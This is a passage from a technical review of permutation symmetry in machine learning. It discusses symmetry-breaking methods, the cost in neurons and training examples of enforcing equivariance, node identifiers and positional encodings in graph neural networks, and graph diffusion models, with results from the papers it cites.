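Their first experiment compresses a random graph into one vector per node, then reconstructs the edges from the distances between vectors. On the ring, an equivariant encoder produces four identical vectors, so the decoder must predict all six possible edges or none, although the ring has four. Without symmetry breaking, the network got 3.9% of edges wrong. Adding random noise reduced the error to 2.3%, while assigning the learned codes in a completely random order reduced it to 1.3% and SymPE to 0.77%. A standard positional encoding for graphs, based on the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edges, reached 0.98%. The ranking fits the conjecture about randomness, but the networks with noise or random order also had about 13% fewer weights than SymPE.

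Another experiment shows why it can be worth keeping equivariance in the distribution rather than dropping it. The network has to find a low-energy pattern in the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down. The symmetries are the translations, rotations and reflections of a square grid, not all permutations. The forces are the same everywhere on the grid, so an equivariant network must return an equally uniform pattern, but for many settings the lowest-energy pattern is a checkerboard or a set of stripes. Lawrence and colleagues trained on 1,024 settings and also tested with about half of the settings rotated by 90 degrees. The lowest possible average energy is −1.60.

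| Network | Energy, ordinary tests | Energy, half rotated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | −1.22 | −0.93 |
| Fully connected, trained on transformed copies | −1.24 | −1.24 |
| Equivariant | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Equivariant with random noise | −1.28 | −1.28 |
| Relaxed convolutions, no longer equivariant | −1.49 | −1.42 |
| Equivariant with SymPE | −1.46 | −1.47 |

The strictly equivariant network did worst on the ordinary tests, behind even the fully connected network. Relaxed convolutions, which let the weights depart from the symmetry permanently, did best on the ordinary tests, but their performance dropped on rotated ones, while SymPE's did not.

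The method's results on generating molecules are harder to interpret. Lawrence and colleagues added it to DiGress, a model that builds molecular graphs by gradually removing noise. The negative log-likelihood of held-out molecules, which is lower when the model assigns them higher probability, fell from 129.7 to 30.3, but the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid rose only from 95.4% to 96.1%. When the nodes received codes but the edges did not, the negative log-likelihood barely improved, to 128.8, yet 96.2% of the molecules were valid. The better likelihood therefore did not lead to visibly better molecules, though validity had little room to improve, since only 97.8% of the molecules in the dataset itself pass the check.

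None of these methods helps if the loss function penalizes a valid answer. Suppose each of the ring's two valid answers appears in half the training data, and the loss is squared error summed over the four nodes. A network that outputs one half everywhere has an error of 1. A network that picks a valid answer at random is right half the time and wrong at all four nodes otherwise, for an average error of 2. Squared error therefore favours the useless symmetric output. The Ising experiment avoids this problem by using the energy itself as the loss, since it is equally low for every optimal pattern. Morris and colleagues avoid it by sorting the outputs and the targets within each orbit before comparing them.

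### Random starting points

In *Multi-Attractor GNNs*, Liu (2026) gets the random choice from the nodes' starting states. Each node starts with random numbers as its state, and the network repeats the same message-passing update until the states settle. Different starting numbers can lead to different answers, which Liu calls attractors. The update is equivariant and the distribution of starting numbers doesn't depend on node order, so the distribution of answers is equivariant too.

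Liu proves that, under regularity conditions on the graphs and their solutions, one such network can come arbitrarily close to a valid answer with probability as near to one as desired. Each family of solutions also has a positive chance of being reached, but this chance is measured over random graphs and random starts together and isn't guaranteed for every graph. The proof requires showing that message passing doesn't erase the differences between nodes. In the ideal process the network approximates, no two nodes have the same state at any finite step, so the states identify the nodes even as they change.

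Designers of many networks of this type deliberately make the update a contraction, which shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor, so that every start leads to the same end state. The random start then has no lasting effect, and the inherited-symmetry argument applies again. Liu shows that the problem also affects graphs without symmetry. When the task is to choose one node of a triangle with random edge weights as a source, every continuous, equivariant contraction misses all three valid answers with positive probability. It must treat the nodes alike when the weights are equal, so by continuity it also fails when they are nearly equal.

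Liu tested the method on an Ising model on a triangular lattice, on dividing protein graphs into modules, and on finding steady states of chemical reactions. The table gives the percentage of outputs that came within 10% of the optimum in the first two tasks, or that satisfied the equations to a set tolerance in the third.

| Task | Multi-attractor network | Same network trained on one designated answer | Network with a unique end state (32 hidden units) |
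| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ising model | 84.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Protein modules | 77.5 | 41.3 | 11.7 |
| Chemical steady states | 83.8 | 18.8 | 0.0 |

The networks with a unique end state always converged, but not to good solutions. A large diffusion model found more distinct optima on the Ising task, 2.60 per graph against 2.16, but it had about 606 times as many parameters and a worse average energy. Liu did not equalize the methods' test-time compute.

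In these tasks, several answers can be correct for reasons other than inherited symmetry. For example, a reaction network with a single changing species can have three steady states, and no relabelling of nodes turns one into another. The results are therefore good evidence against forcing a model to give one answer where several exist, but they don't show how much of the failure comes from permutation symmetry.

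### The cost in neurons

Now suppose the target is equivariant, so that inherited symmetry is no obstacle. A large enough equivariant network may be able to represent it, but a network of fixed size may not. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation via the Lens of Expressive Power*, study this cost for two-layer networks of the form

F(x) = Σ βᵢ σ(αᵢ·x), where σ(z) = max(z, 0).

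Each term is one neuron. Their example is the function

s(a, b) = max(|a|, |b|, |a − b|),

which stays the same if a and b trade places or if both change sign. The symmetry group therefore has four members, and only the swap is a permutation.

With one neuron, an unconstrained network can partly approximate s, for instance by σ(a). An invariant network can't, because a single neuron outputs zero on one side of a line through the origin, and invariance to the sign change forces it to output zero on the other side too.

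With three neurons, an unconstrained network represents s exactly, because

s(a, b) = σ(a) + σ(−b) + σ(b − a).

This network is invariant as a whole, but its individual layers are not equivariant, and people usually build equivariance into every layer. For a layer to be equivariant, the group can only permute its hidden neurons, possibly rescaling them by positive factors. The hidden layer must then contain σ(a), σ(−a), σ(b), σ(−b), σ(b − a) and σ(a − b), which is six neurons instead of three.

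Much of the difficulty in this example comes from the sign change, but permutation symmetry alone can still make a function harder to represent. The larger of two numbers, max(a, b), equals σ(a − b) + σ(b) − σ(−b), so three neurons suffice. A layer-wise equivariant network needs four: σ(a − b), σ(b − a), σ(a + b) and σ(−a − b). Symmetry can also make a single neuron less accurate, because a swap-invariant neuron depends only on a + b. If it approximates |a − b| for independent standard Gaussian a and b, its mean squared error is at least 1.59, compared with 1 for the unconstrained neuron σ(a − b).

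Chen and colleagues then ask how much larger the network must be to make up for this. If a network is invariant as a whole, a layer-wise equivariant network of at most twice its size can represent the same function. This increase is modest and doesn't depend on the size of the group.

The guarantee is much weaker when no network of the given size can represent the target exactly. In that case, Chen and colleagues average the best unconstrained network over the group. This can't raise the error if the input distribution is invariant, but it requires a copy of each neuron for every member of the group, or N! copies for permutations of N items. A sensible design may need far fewer neurons, but this upper bound is too large to be a useful guarantee for the full permutation group.

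A larger network does not necessarily have more free weights, because the copies share theirs. In the example, the equivariant network has six neurons and five free parameters, while the unconstrained one has three neurons and nine free parameters. Chen and colleagues infer that the larger network should generalise better. This inference is reasonable and agrees with the linear-regression formula, but it relies on counting parameters, so it has the same gap as the older theory based on upper bounds.

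### When the training procedure is symmetric

A fully connected network, in which every input feeds every neuron of the first layer, has no built-in permutation symmetry, so the function it learns can depend on the order of its inputs in any way. But the procedure that trains it usually does have a symmetry. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) call a learning algorithm equivariant if applying the same transformation to all the training and test inputs leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged.

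To see why this holds for permutations, let W be the first layer's weights, with independent and identically distributed starting values. If P shuffles the input coordinates, the first layer computes WPx instead of Wx, so a network with weights W on shuffled data behaves like one with weights WP on the original data. WP is W with its columns reordered, and is equally likely as a starting point. Gradient descent preserves the match between the two networks at every step. Shuffling the pixels of every image in a dataset in the same way therefore doesn't change how well such a network learns, on average.

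Shuffling an image's pixels so that neighbours are scattered will generally hurt a convolutional network, because it applies the same small set of weights to each patch of neighbouring pixels. A fully connected network avoids this harm only because it never benefited from the pixels' arrangement.

If all orderings of an input are equally likely, an equivariant algorithm does equally well on a target and on every shuffled version of it. The number of examples needed to tell all these versions apart is therefore a lower bound on the number needed to learn any one of them.

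For example, let the input be 784 random signs, as many as there are pixels in a 28 × 28 image, and let the target be

y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₇₈₃x₇₈₄.

A convolutional network with a window of two inputs that moves two places at a time only has to learn what each of the four possible pairs of signs contributes to the sum. Four suitable examples are enough to determine this for any input length.

Shuffling the 784 inputs turns the target into a sum over another pairing of them, and there are about 2³²⁰⁴ pairings. Any two of the resulting targets differ by at least 4 in mean squared value, so a predictor with an error below 1 identifies the pairing. Each label takes one of 393 values, so it carries at most 8.6 bits. An equivariant algorithm therefore needs at least 372 examples to have an even chance of an error below 1. For large inputs, this bound grows in proportion to the number of inputs,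 while the convolutional network still needs four examples. The bound comes only from counting, and an actual fully connected network may need far more examples. It applies even to a fully connected network that can represent the target perfectly.

### Modular addition

The difficulty is much greater when an equivariant algorithm also acts as a kernel method. Mohamadi and colleagues prove this for addition modulo p, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. In their regression version, the network receives three numbers a, b and c and should output p if a + b equals c modulo p, and 0 otherwise. Each number is encoded as a list of p coordinates, with a single 1 and the rest 0, so the input doesn't show the order of the numbers, and shuffling the coordinates only renames them.

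They show that a permutation-equivariant kernel method can't reach a small error without training on at least a constant fraction of all p³ triples. In the classification version, where the input is a and b and the output is their sum, the method must train on a constant fraction of all p² pairs.

A short calculation for the regression version shows why. After n examples, a kernel method can only combine n functions, one for the similarity to each example, and it fixed these before seeing any labels. The target has mean 1 and variance p − 1. If one subtracts the mean and renames the numbers in all possible ways, separately for a, b and c, the resulting targets fill a space of (p − 1)³ dimensions with no preferred direction. On average, n functions can account for at most a fraction n/(p − 1)³ of a target's variance. Equivariance makes the expected error on ordinary addition equal to that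 average, so

expected squared error ≥ (p − 1)(1 − n/(p − 1)³).

For p = 47, halving the error of a constant guess takes at least 48,668 of the 103,823 triples.

Neural networks can still learn modular addition from much less data, often through grokking, in which a network fits its training data first and generalises only much later. Early in training, a wide network behaves like a kernel method whose kernel depends on its starting weights. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a network can fit all its training data in this phase, and their lower bound explains why it doesn't generalise. Later, a weak penalty on the largest weight pushes the network out of this phase, and its features adapt to the task.

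Networks that fit the data with small weights provably generalise from about p² triples, a fraction of order 1/p, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For classification, they need about p^(5/3) pairs instead of a constant fraction of p². In experiments, the network's kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights shortened the delay between fitting and generalising, and could remove it.

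Gradient descent is still permutation-equivariant in the later phase, so feature learning does not break the symmetry. Feature learning is not subject to the limit on kernel methods, which is much stricter than the limit from symmetry alone. For p = 47, the counting argument from the pixel example rules out learning the classification task from fewer than about 100 of the 2,209 pairs. An equivariant algorithm can learn every renamed version of the addition table equally well and still learn each one quickly, as long as its features can adapt to the version it is trained on.

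The symmetry of training also affects networks that break permutation equivariance on purpose. For example, a transformer without a causal mask can learn a separate code for each position, starting from independent random values. These codes let it represent functions that depend on order, but its training treats every fixed reordering of the positions alike, so it has to learn from data that positions 5 and 6 are neighbours. Sine and cosine codes provide this information before training by giving nearby positions similar values.

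## Do node identifiers and positional encodings help graph networks generalise?

Giving every node of a graph a random identifier lets a message-passing network represent functions it otherwise couldn't, but it made predictions worse on most real datasets in the studies below. Encodings computed from the graph's structure did less harm and sometimes helped. People add either one mainly because message-passing networks give identical outputs for some pairs of different graphs.

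### Two triangles and a ring of six

The Weisfeiler-Leman test describes this limit exactly. It compares two graphs by colouring their nodes. Nodes start with the same colour, or with colours that reflect their features. In each round, every node gets a new colour based on its current colour and its neighbours' colours, counting repeats. Two nodes get the same new colour only if both of these match. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs. If further rounds stop separating nodes that share a colour and the counts still match, the test is inconclusive.

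Colour refinement cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes, a pair that *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (Nerem, Black and colleagues, 2026) uses as a building block. Every node in either graph has two neighbours, so all twelve nodes still share a colour after every round.

A message-passing network updates each node using the same information as the test. Nodes with the same colour therefore have the same state, and the network gives both graphs the same output whatever its weights. Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026), in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, recall the result that such networks are at most as powerful as the test.

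Permutation equivariance does not prevent a network from distinguishing the two triangles from the ring. If A is the adjacency matrix, the trace of A³ counts the walks that return to their starting node after three steps. It is 12 for the two triangles and 0 for the ring. Renumbering the nodes turns A³ into PA³Pᵀ, which has the same trace, so the count is permutation invariant. An equivariant network that keeps a state for every pair of nodes could compute it. Such networks usually need too much memory, as Gonon and colleagues note, so people look for ways to strengthen ordinary message passing.

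### How random identifiers remove the limit

Suppose the nodes of a triangle carry the identifiers 1, 2 and 3. Node 2 can send node 1 a list of its neighbours, 1 and 3. Node 3 is also a neighbour of node 1, so node 1 lies on a triangle. In the ring 1–2–3–4–5–6–1, node 2 sends the same list, but node 3 is not a neighbour of node 1.

Gonon and colleagues prove a much more general result for graphs of a fixed size. With identifiers that are distinct with high probability, a standard kind of message-passing network can approximate any measurable permutation-equivariant function to any desired accuracy, with probability arbitrarily close to one.

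The identifiers are arbitrary, though, and by the stabiliser argument, holding a different one fixed at each node removes all the symmetry. The usual remedy is to draw new random identifiers every time the network runs. Let h(X, R, A) be the network's output with identifiers R. If R and PR are equally likely, then

P E[h(X, R, A)] = E[h(PX, PR, PAPᵀ)]
= E[h(PX, R, PAPᵀ)].

The average output is therefore equivariant, but the output of a single run is not, because renumbering the nodes while keeping the same draw gives the identifiers to different nodes.

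Random signs illustrate the difference between one run and the average. Each node gets +1 or −1 with equal probability, and these signs form a vector x. Three rounds of summing over neighbours produce A³x. Multiplying each node's result by its own sign and adding the products gives xᵀA³x. The signs of different nodes are independent, so their products average to zero and the expected total is the trace of A³. The network's average output is therefore 12 for the two triangles and 0 for the ring.

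A single run does little to distinguish the two triangles from the ring. Depending on the draw, the triangles give 0, 24 or 48, and the ring gives values between −48 and 48. The standard deviations are about 15 and 16, both larger than the difference of 12 between the averages. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviations to about 1.5 and 1.6.

Each node in this example gets a single random bit, so the signs aren't unique identifiers. Nerem and colleagues found that trained networks often don't need uniqueness either. They took networks trained with continuous random features and, without retraining, rounded each feature to one of two values. On EXP, a benchmark of pairs of graphs that encode logical formulas and that the Weisfeiler-Leman test can't tell apart, the accuracy of a network with one random number per node fell from 98.68% to 98.62%. On finding the nodes that lie on triangles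 in graphs of 100 nodes, the ROC-AUC (the chance that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) fell from 93.98% to 93.35%.

They also prove that some tasks need only a fixed number of colours and runs, regardless of graph size. For example, with four colours and 32 runs, a suitable network has at least a 95% chance of detecting a four-node path that starts at a given node, and it never reports a path that isn't there. Such a path exists in the ring of six but not in the triangles.

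Other tasks don't scale like this. Nerem and colleagues construct pairs of graphs for which the number of runs needed to separate them grows exponentially with the number of nodes, if the number of colours is fixed. A version of the Weisfeiler-Leman test that colours pairs of nodes can separate these graphs. So no single network can approximate every invariant function on graphs of all sizes if its sensitivity to the random features doesn't grow with the graph. This doesn't contradict the universality result for a fixed size, which allows a different network for each size.

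### The price in training examples

A network given node identifiers has to learn from data that their values don't matter. The nodes of the six-node ring can be numbered 1 to 6 in 60 different ways, and those of the two triangles in 10, so a task with two graphs becomes a task with 70 numbered graphs.

In *On the Expressivity and Sample Complexity of Node-Individualized Graph Neural Networks*, Pellizzoni, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove that the VC dimension of a large enough message-passing network equals the number of graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman test can tell apart once the identifiers are attached. In the example this count is 70, so the network could learn any assignment of answers to the 70 numbered graphs, including one that gives the same ring different answers under different numberings. Over the set of all graphs with n nodes, numbering the nodes in arbitrary order multiplies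 the VC dimension by about n!, the same factor that permutation invariance saves in kernel regression.

Like the earlier results on VC dimension, this gives only an upper bound on the generalisation gap. It also assumes the network can be exponentially large in the number of nodes.

Pellizzoni and colleagues use the Tinhofer algorithm to assign identifiers, rather than choosing them arbitrarily. The algorithm runs the colouring procedure and, when several nodes share a colour, singles one out and continues until it has put all the nodes in order. If the Weisfeiler-Leman test can tell a graph from every other graph, the result is the same numbered graph whichever tied node the algorithm picks. On such graphs, these identifiers don't increase the VC dimension.

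Node numberings can still make similar graphs look different. Replacing one atom in a molecule may move it to another place in the order and so change the numbers of many other atoms. Pellizzoni and colleagues measure this effect with a covering number, the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the training graphs after numbering. If the network's output changes little between similar graphs, a smaller covering number gives a tighter bound on the generalisation gap. They therefore propose a weak Tinhofer scheme, which numbers nodes only within each colour. A node with a unique colour needs no number, and changing one atom then often leaves the other numbers unchanged.

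Their experiments on detecting small patterns separate the effect of identifiers from that of message passing. Each dataset has 1,000 graphs in which every node has three neighbours. They tested an ordinary message-passing network and one that processes each node's surroundings separately, then takes the maximum over nodes. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The last pattern is two nodes joined to the same three others.

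| Network | Identifiers | Triangle | 4-cycle | 5-cycle | Two joined to three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | None | 49.0 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary | Arbitrary order | 59.8 | 60.6 | 50.4 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary | Tinhofer | 62.0 | 61.4 | 47.0 | 62.0 |
| Node by node | None | 100.0 | 73.6 | 89.4 | 74.2 |
| Node by node | Arbitrary order | 100.0 | 93.2 | 90.6 | 71.6 |
| Node by node | Tinhofer | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

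The ordinary network reached 100% training accuracy on all four patterns with either kind of identifier, but it did little better than guessing on new graphs because it had memorised the numbered graphs it was trained on. The node-by-node network found every triangle without identifiers, which confirms that a fully equivariant design can solve this task. Identifiers helped with larger patterns, but mainly when they came from the graph's structure and only had to cover a small neighbourhood.

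### Training the output to ignore the identifiers

Networks with random identifiers can also fail by not using them. In *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2024), Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues trained networks to decide whether each node in a graph lies on a triangle. Each graph had 100 nodes and was grown by attaching each new node with two edges. A network in which every node had the same constant feature scored 75.35%, and one with fresh random identifiers at every pass scored 74.87%. Redrawing the identifiers of test nodes almost never changed a prediction, which suggests the network had learned to ignore them.

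On real data the problem was different, because the networks used the identifiers but their answers depended on which ones were drawn. Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) measured this in an updated version of the work, *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, using an invariance ratio, the share of identifier draws that give a network's most common answer. On a citation network and three molecular datasets, the ratio started fairly high and in most cases fell during training, even though every epoch used new identifiers. Some ratios came close to 0.5, the lowest possible value with two classes.

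Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that one fix, requiring every layer to ignore the identifiers' values, adds no expressive power in networks that add up their messages. If the first layer's output doesn't depend on the identifiers, no later layer receives any information about them.

Requiring invariance only in the last of three layers is enough to go beyond the Weisfeiler-Leman limit. Their construction detects triangles as follows:

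1. Each node adds up encodings of its neighbours' identifiers.
2. Each node compares its sum with the sum at each neighbour, which gives a large value if the two nodes have a neighbour in common.
3. Each node checks whether the total exceeds a threshold.

The values in the first two steps change with the identifiers, but the yes-or-no answer in the third doesn't.

Their training method, ICON, follows this pattern. It runs the network on the same graph with two independently drawn sets of identifiers and adds the mean squared difference between the two final-layer outputs to the loss. Earlier layers can still use the identifiers.

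On the triangle task, the extra loss raised accuracy from 74.87% to 88.45%. On denser graphs, where each new node was added with three edges instead of two, accuracy was 78.20%, compared with 57.02% for random identifiers alone and 53.70% with no identifiers. The 2025 version repeats the test with two other architectures, which reached 90.95% and 89.71% on graphs like those in training. These results are strong evidence that the earlier failure came from training, since the networks had the same identifiers with and without the extra loss. On EXP, where random identifiers alone already gave almost perfect accuracy, the extra loss made the network learn faster.

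The results on real data are less clear. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared five architectures on six datasets. With eight random numbers per node as the identifier, networks with plain random identifiers scored below those without identifiers in all 30 combinations. With 64 numbers per node, ICON beat random identifiers in every combination and beat no identifiers in 23 of the 30. Many of those gains are small. On the citation network, one architecture improved from 72.05% to 73.66%, with standard deviations above one point and only three training runs. The penalty may also help by making the network less sensitive to noise, rather than by letting it use information from the identifiers.

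### What an identifier-independent network can compute

In *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) ask which yes-or-no questions about a node a network can answer if its answer must be the same for every choice of distinct identifiers. The result depends on details that the earlier theorem leaves out.

A network that adds up messages and applies only continuous functions can't determine whether a node lies on a triangle if identifiers can be any distinct real numbers. If a triangle's nodes have identifiers a, b, c and a ring of six nodes has a, b, c, a, b, c in order, message passing can't distinguish a ring node from the triangle node with the same identifier. So if the network's output is positive on the triangle, meaning "yes", it is also positive on the ring. A tiny change makes the ring's identifiers distinct,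 and by continuity the output stays positive. Since the answer can't depend on the identifiers, the network must output "yes" for the ring under every choice of distinct identifiers, although the ring contains no triangle.

This conflicts with the three-layer construction, which the 2025 paper presents as valid for any unique identifiers. Soeteman and colleagues also identify the missing condition, a fixed minimum gap between any two identifiers, which holds when the computer stores numbers with fixed precision. Under that condition, continuous networks can answer every question that depends only on a node's surroundings up to a fixed distance. Networks with discontinuous functions can do the same even without a minimum gap.

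A network must be very sensitive to distinguish nodes whose random identifiers differ only slightly. If each of 100 nodes gets one random number between 0 and 1, the closest two differ by only about 0.0001 on average. In the triangle experiments, each node got 64 random numbers, so two nodes were unlikely to have nearly identical identifiers.

Whether identifiers help also depends on how the network combines messages. A network that takes the maximum over neighbours can't count them without identifiers. With identifiers, it can tell in one round whether a node has at least two neighbours, by checking whether the largest and smallest identifiers among them differ. The answer is the same however the identifiers are assigned.

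Soeteman and colleagues prove that, for one class of networks that take maxima, no algorithm can always decide whether a network's output is independent of the node identifiers. Redrawing the identifiers thousands of times, as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues did, can reveal a dependence but can't rule one out.

### Encodings computed from the graph

Another option is to give nodes extra features computed from the edges. These features can stay with their nodes when the node numbering changes, unlike the sinusoidal codes that some graph generators assign in an arbitrary node order.

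A random-walk encoding is based on a walk that starts at a node and moves to a random neighbour at each step. It lists the probabilities that the walk is back at the starting node after one step, two steps and so on. After three steps, the probability is 1/4 for every node in the two triangles and 0 for every node in the ring of six, so the encoding distinguishes the two graphs that plain message passing can't tell apart. It is fully equivariant, so it can't help a network select two opposite nodes of the four-node ring.

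A Laplacian encoding uses eigenvectors of the matrix L = I − D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), where A is the adjacency matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. Each node's encoding consists of its entries in the first k nontrivial eigenvectors. *Can TabPFN Compete with GNNs for Node Classification via Graph Tabularization?* (2025) describes the result as a coordinate system in which nearby nodes have similar values.

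These coordinates are partly arbitrary. If u is an eigenvector, so is −u, and the graph gives no reason to prefer either. For a path of three nodes, one eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0, −1). The two ends are interchangeable, yet the encoding gives them different values, and which end is positive depends on the sign the solver returns. Eight eigenvectors allow 256 combinations of signs. When two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, as in the ring of six, any rotation of the pair is equally valid, so there are infinitely many possible encodings. Pellizzoni and colleagues note that Laplacian encodings are therefore not equivariant in general and can raise the VC dimension, while random-walk encodings are equivariant. According to *Learning Efficient Positional Encodings with Graph Neural Networks* (2025), small changes to a graph can also change its eigenvectors significantly.

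Pellizzoni and colleagues compared networks without identifiers, with several kinds of identifier, and with a Laplacian encoding on the same datasets. NCI1 and Mutagenicity contain molecules, and IMDB and COLLAB contain social networks. The table gives test accuracy in percent for a five-layer network.

| Extra node features | NCI1 | Mutagenicity | IMDB | COLLAB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.8 | 83.0 | 71.8 | 56.1 |
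| Arbitrary order | 67.8 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| Random noise | 67.1 | 73.1 | 62.4 | 56.8 |
| Tinhofer | 71.5 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 64.8 |
| Weak Tinhofer | 81.9 | 82.6 | 67.8 | 79.5 |
| Laplacian encoding | 77.3 | 76.2 | 68.0 | 74.6 |

On the molecules, every addition lowered accuracy, although the loss from the weak Tinhofer scheme was small. All the networks fitted the training molecules almost perfectly, so the differences come from generalisation. The Weisfeiler-Leman test already distinguishes most of these molecules, which leaves little for identifiers to add. Accuracy also broadly fell as the covering number rose. For NCI1, the covering number relative to the dataset size was 0.09 without additions, 0.20 with weak Tinhofer identifiers, 0.59 with the Laplacian encoding and about 0.7 with random noise.

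Most of the Laplacian encoding's large apparent benefit on COLLAB comes from a poor baseline. The five-layer network without additions reached only about 57% accuracy on its training data, so training had failed to find good weights. A two-layer network scored 75.3% without additions and 75.8% with the Laplacian encoding. The weak Tinhofer scheme still helped the two-layer network, which scored 80.8% with it.

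The best encoding may depend on the kind of graph. *Graph Self-Supervised Learning with Learnable Structural and Positional Encodings* (2025) found that encodings of closed walks mattered more for classifying molecules, where rings and other small patterns carry much of the information, while positional encodings mattered more for dense graphs like those in IMDB. This finding compares the two encodings with each other, so it doesn't conflict with the result that a Laplacian encoding did no better on IMDB than no encoding.

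An encoding's power to distinguish graphs is a poor guide to how well it will predict. *Graph Alignment for Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks and Learning Positional Encodings* (2025) tested encodings on predicting chemical properties, using a transformer that had no other information about the bonds between atoms. The paper's own learned encoding predicted as well as the others or better, even though it can't distinguish more graphs than the Weisfeiler-Leman test and all the others can.

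## Does breaking permutation symmetry help models that generate graphs?

Breaking permutation symmetry has helped some models that generate graphs. The evidence is strongest for models that generate one graph from another, such as the reactants of a chemical reaction from its product. When a model isn't given another graph to work from, breaking the symmetry can speed up training, but it also makes the model more prone to copying its training graphs.

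Most of the models in this section are diffusion models. In training, random noise corrupts real graphs, and a network called the denoiser learns to recover the originals. To generate a new graph, the model starts from pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

### Why every ordering gets the same probability

Let A_T be the noise at the start of generation and A₀ the finished adjacency matrix. Suppose the starting distribution is order-free, so that A_T and PA_TPᵀ are equally likely for every permutation P, and suppose the denoiser is equivariant. A step from PA_tPᵀ to PA_{t−1}Pᵀ then has the same probability as the step from A_t to A_{t−1}. Every sequence of steps that ends in A₀ therefore has an equally likely reordered version that ends in PA₀Pᵀ. Adding up all the sequences gives

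p(PA₀Pᵀ) = p(A₀).

Permutation invariance limits how closely a model can match its training data. A path of three nodes has three possible adjacency matrices, one for each choice of the middle node. If the data contains only one of them, an unrestricted model can give that matrix a probability of 1, while an invariant model can give it at most 1/3 because it must give all three the same probability. A graph of 16 nodes with no automorphism except the identity has 16! adjacency matrices, or about 2 × 10¹³, so an invariant model can give each one a probability of at most 1/16!.

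Yan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *SwinGNN*, argue that this makes the target harder to learn. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the noisy training data follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one centred on each matrix in the target. The best possible denoiser returns a weighted average of these centres,

D(Ã) = Σ wᵢAᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖Ã − Aᵢ‖²/2σ²),

where Ã is the noisy matrix and the weights add up to 1. For m training graphs, an unrestricted denoiser has m centres to learn. An equivariant one has up to n!·m.

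The number of centres is a poor measure of difficulty because an equivariant network that fits one ordering automatically fits the others. Yan and colleagues prove that, for an equivariant denoiser, training on the stored matrices is equivalent to training on all their reorderings, provided each graph has the same number of distinct orderings. They also derive a lower bound on the number of training samples that grows in proportion to the number of orderings, but it applies only to networks without built-in symmetry. They leave the equivariant case to future work.

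If there is only one training graph, an equivariant denoiser has to find which orderings of the graph lie closest to the noisy matrix, which can be hard when there is a lot of noise. An unrestricted denoiser can instead return the same stored matrix for every input, but this is memorisation, so it helps only if the aim is to reproduce the training data.

### A test that rewards copying

Yan and colleagues tested their argument on ten random graphs with 16 nodes each. Within each graph, every node had the same number of neighbours. They compared two equivariant models with two non-equivariant ones. The equivariant models were DiGress, the molecule generator from the earlier experiments on symmetry breaking, and PPGN, a more expressive network that keeps a state for every pair of nodes. The non-equivariant models were SwinGNN, which they designed themselves, and PPGN with an encoding of each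 node's number. They trained the non-equivariant models on between 1 and 500 reorderings of each graph.

The score was the share of 100 generated graphs that matched one of the ten training graphs, ignoring how the nodes were numbered. The non-equivariant models scored very well when trained on few reorderings of the training graphs, but their scores fell sharply with more reorderings. Neither equivariant model scored high.

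This result supports the claim that a fixed order makes a small dataset easier to fit, but it isn't evidence of better generalisation, because a model that produced only new graphs of the right kind would have scored zero.

### Restoring invariance by shuffling the output

A model can give all orderings of a graph the same probability without an equivariant denoiser. Yan and colleagues generate a matrix A with a non-equivariant model, draw a permutation R uniformly at random, and return RARᵀ. For any fixed permutation P, the product PR is also uniformly distributed, so PRARᵀPᵀ has the same distribution as RARᵀ, which makes the distribution of samples exactly permutation invariant.

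Shuffling the nodes of a generated graph takes almost no compute and works with any graph generator, but it can't improve the graph itself. If the model copies a training graph, the shuffled output is still a copy. Shuffling also makes it harder to calculate the probability of a particular graph, because the calculation requires a sum over as many as n! node orderings.

Shuffling the output also does not determine which node order to use in training. Zhou, Chen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Diffusion Models with Symmetries through Canonicalization*, first put each sample into a standard order or pose and then train an unconstrained model on them. Two copies of the same graph are then represented by the same matrix during training, however their nodes were originally numbered.

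### What the SwinGNN benchmarks measure

SwinGNN treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as an item and applies self-attention within small square windows of the matrix, shifting the windows between layers. For n nodes and windows of width M, this reduces the computation for attention from order n⁴ to order n²M². The windowing breaks permutation equivariance because the node numbering determines which entries share a window.

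Comparing PPGN with and without node numbers is more informative about symmetry, because the rest of the network is the same. The table gives the distance between generated and test graphs on three statistics, multiplied by 1,000. Lower values are better. Clustering measures how often a node's neighbours are joined to each other.

| Dataset and statistic | PPGN | PPGN with node numbers | SwinGNN |
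| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small citation graphs: degrees | 2.37 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| Small citation graphs: clustering | 37.7 | 37.6 | 21.2 |
| Small citation graphs: small subgraphs | 4.71 | 4.94 | 3.58 |
| Two communities: degrees | 11.4 | 2.20 | 2.98 |
| Two communities: clustering | 174 | 93.7 | 51.1 |
| Two communities: small subgraphs | 41.5 | 37.6 | 4.33 |
| Grids: degrees | 177 | 84.8 | 0.0002 |
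| Grids: clustering | 1.47 | 53.7 | 0.00 |
| Grids: small subgraphs | 152 | 7.94 | 0.007 |

Node numbers improved seven of the nine results, one of them negligibly, and made the clustering of grids much worse. Each result is based on only 20 or 40 generated graphs.

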